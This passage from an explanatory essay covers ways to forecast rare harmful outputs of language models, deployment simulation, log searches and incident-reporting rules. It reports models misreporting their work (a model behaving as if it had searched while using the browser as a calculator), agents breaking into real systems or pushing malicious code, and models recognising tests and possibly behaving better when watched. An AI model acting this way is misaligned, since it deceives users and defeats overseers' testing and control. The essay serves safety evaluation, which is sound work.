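4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. The score that one query in n exceeds is Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and the matching probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

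The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of random quantity, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm in step 3 falls at a constant rate as the score rises.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous one has a 1 in 1 million chance of producing the bad output, and the tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 100 million chance. A line through those two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −27.9.

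| Rank of the query | Score | Chance of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |

This test would probably produce no bad answers, but the worst of a million queries is forecast to produce a bad answer about once in 340 attempts.

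Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

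Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller experiment measured how often the answers to each query contained a key piece of harmful information. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query got such an answer more than half the time but a later query did.

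These experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. People who want to misuse a model can change their queries once they see how it responds, which breaks that assumption.

A failure cluster can make the forecast wrong even when the assumption holds. Suppose one query in 100,000 describes a rare situation in which the model fails 30% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including that situation, so the ten highest scores would almost always come from other kinds of query, and the line would not reflect it. A billion queries would include the situation about 10,000 times, and the model would fail on about 3,000 of them.

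*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) acknowledges this problem and proposes changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, the researchers repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that its results on the test set predict its worst results on the deployment set. This could reduce surprises from kinds of input that are rare in the deployment set, but it offers less protection against kinds missing from both sets.

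### Estimating rare outputs directly

Another approach estimates very small probabilities without extrapolating from a line. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways to do this on tiny models with one to four layers. For each kind of input, such as random computer code, they estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token.

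They ran the models about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities of tokens, then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Importance sampling, the method described earlier for rare road scenes, gave the best estimates. But it has to find an input that causes the output, which may be as hard as the original problem. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need such an input. One version splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

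*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out weaknesses in both methods. Importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, which would look like proof of safety. The version of activation extrapolation described above tends to overestimate the probability because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

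One way to estimate a tiny probability is to break it into a product of larger ones. For example, a 1 in 100 million chance can be split into eight steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. At each step, the algorithm keeps the patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the rare output, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold for how close the next patterns must come.

Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with

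loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high, so a method that overestimates can score best under rules like this. Parulekar and Liu's method often did better when both errors counted about equally. Overestimating the risk of a catastrophic failure is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to larger models and to the answers instead of the inputs. The study first took the single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, as many safety tests do. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the study sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

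One way to avoid taking 10,000 samples each time is to sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by shifting its internal activity away from refusal. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 200 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely there as in the real model, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 200 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 5,000. The method matched random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

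It also showed how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Testing one wording of a question may therefore reveal little about how a model responds to other wordings, which is also a reason for caution about the medical triage results described earlier.

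The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups, so this was easier than forecasting for requests on new subjects.

Angell and colleagues' method needs a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their frontier models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a product of larger probabilities, as Parulekar and Liu do, but needs only the model's responses. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to estimate how likely a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, would be across a realistic population of users. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

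### Tests built from real conversations

All of these methods need someone to name the bad output and choose the queries. A developer that already has a model in use can take the queries from users' conversations with it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Software examines the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds.

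They applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. They also looked back at earlier releases.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI had not been tracking this failure, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They report that the simulation would have revealed it before release. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that they know of from ChatGPT traffic in that period, so it is limited evidence that the method would find others.

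For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 92% of the cases that could be compared with OpenAI's older tests. Those tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused failures before, were right in 54% of cases, close to chance. The simulation did not clearly beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, because many barely moved. Its advantage was in predicting the rates that did change, which matter most to a team deciding whether to release an update.

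The worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

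Agents are harder to simulate because each step can change files or contact outside systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies, giving it access to the original run, a copy of the code and a record of past replies. A judge model that was shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

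Random conversations contain few dangerous situations. The four releases averaged about 325,000 conversations each. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, a sample of that size would include about 160 such cases. If the model answered all of them safely, the rule of three would put its failure rate in such cases below about 2%. That is a weak guarantee when more than a million people a week have such conversations.

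The sample also left out conversations with attached files and those that users had marked as temporary, which may include some of the most sensitive. Williams and colleagues accept that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest using importance sampling to include more risky conversations.

Outside researchers can make similar forecasts with public data. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

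### Searching conversations and agent logs

Developers can also look for patterns in real use without deciding in advance what to count. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, has a language model summarise each conversation without personal details, then groups similar summaries. Staff see descriptions of these groups instead of individual conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

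Clio hides small groups of conversations to protect privacy, which makes failure clusters harder to find because they may involve only a handful of people. If the minimum were 1,000 conversations, a situation that came up once in 100,000 would stay hidden until Clio had processed 100 million. Clustering also shows what people talk about more readily than whether the model answered well, so someone still has to check the replies in each group.

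For agents, the equivalent is a search of their logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Simple software first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then read.

The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only 47% of such cases would have a 5% chance of catching all four. The first stage would also miss any harmful behaviour that left no sign of internet access.

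Even so, log searches uncovered failures that Anthropic's hand-written tests had missed. The fourth incident, which staff found in August, had happened in January.

### Who must report an incident

A company that finds such a failure in its own records may have to report it to the authorities. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the developer of a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

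Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, though a voluntary code of practice does.

| | Standing General Order | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies with driver assistance or automated driving | Developers of frontier models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
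| To whom | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | Five days for the most serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Without undue delay |

California's law has a much higher threshold than the Standing General Order, which covers any Level 2 crash in which an airbag deploys. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the covered incidents, which include model tampering that causes serious harm, loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. They also include a catastrophic risk that comes true, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even thousands of cases in which a chatbot tells someone with a medical emergency to wait two days would not clearly fit any of these categories.

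The public will also see less about frontier model incidents than about vehicle crashes. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, although companies can keep the narratives confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). Annual totals could show that incidents were becoming more common, but probably not that they happened in the same unusual situation. Officials can see more, because each report must state what happened and when, and the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

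Members of the public can also report incidents, which could reveal failures that a developer has not noticed. But California's deadline, like NHTSA's, starts only when the company learns of the incident. If an intrusion happens in January and nobody notices it until August, the company can still report it on time in September.

### When one failure is too many

NHTSA began its Autopilot investigation after eleven crashes. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, waiting for that many would be unacceptable, so incident reports cannot be the main evidence that such a failure is unlikely. Developers need evidence from less harmful events or from tests.

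Near misses are one source of evidence about rare failures. The agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project showed what the model would do, and the maintainer's refusal limited the damage. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a cluster of failures sooner.

Estimating catastrophic risk from near misses is hard because the estimate depends on what share of them would normally end in disaster, and nobody can measure that share for a kind of disaster that has never happened. If a company records 12 near misses a year and one in 200 would normally end in disaster, it should expect a disaster about once every 17 years. If the share is one in 20, it should expect one about every 20 months.

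Milder failures are similarly limited as evidence. They are useful if the catastrophe would be a more extreme version of the same behaviour, such as a reckless agent reaching a hospital's computers instead of a small company's. But they would give little warning of a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do something far more serious.

Testers can deliberately provoke serious failures, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that doing so may itself be dangerous. The security exercises that reached real companies in 2026 support that warning.

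All of this evidence is less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. When the model was not asked, its reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and in 0.018% of samples from real use.

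If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, extreme-value forecasts will extrapolate from failure probabilities that are too low, and a larger test will not correct the error. Simulated deployments were much closer to real use, and all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. But that realism comes from copying real conversations. Testers must invent a scene for a catastrophic situation that has never come up, and the model is more likely to recognise an invented scene as a test.

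Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) faces these problems in arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. One of its claims concerns "context-dependent misalignment", bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations. A severe form would be a failure cluster. Anthropic judges the expected harm from unknown cases to be low, but acknowledges that such behaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

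METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

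That last doubt weakens the reassurance considerably. Suppose the methods would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that the risk is high should still see a chance of about 9% after reading a favourable report. The argument from limited capability is stronger, but it needs to be made again for each more capable model, and it fails if a model can hide what it can do.

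Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside auditors face a more basic problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to do well on them.

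Better access can still change what reviewers conclude. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
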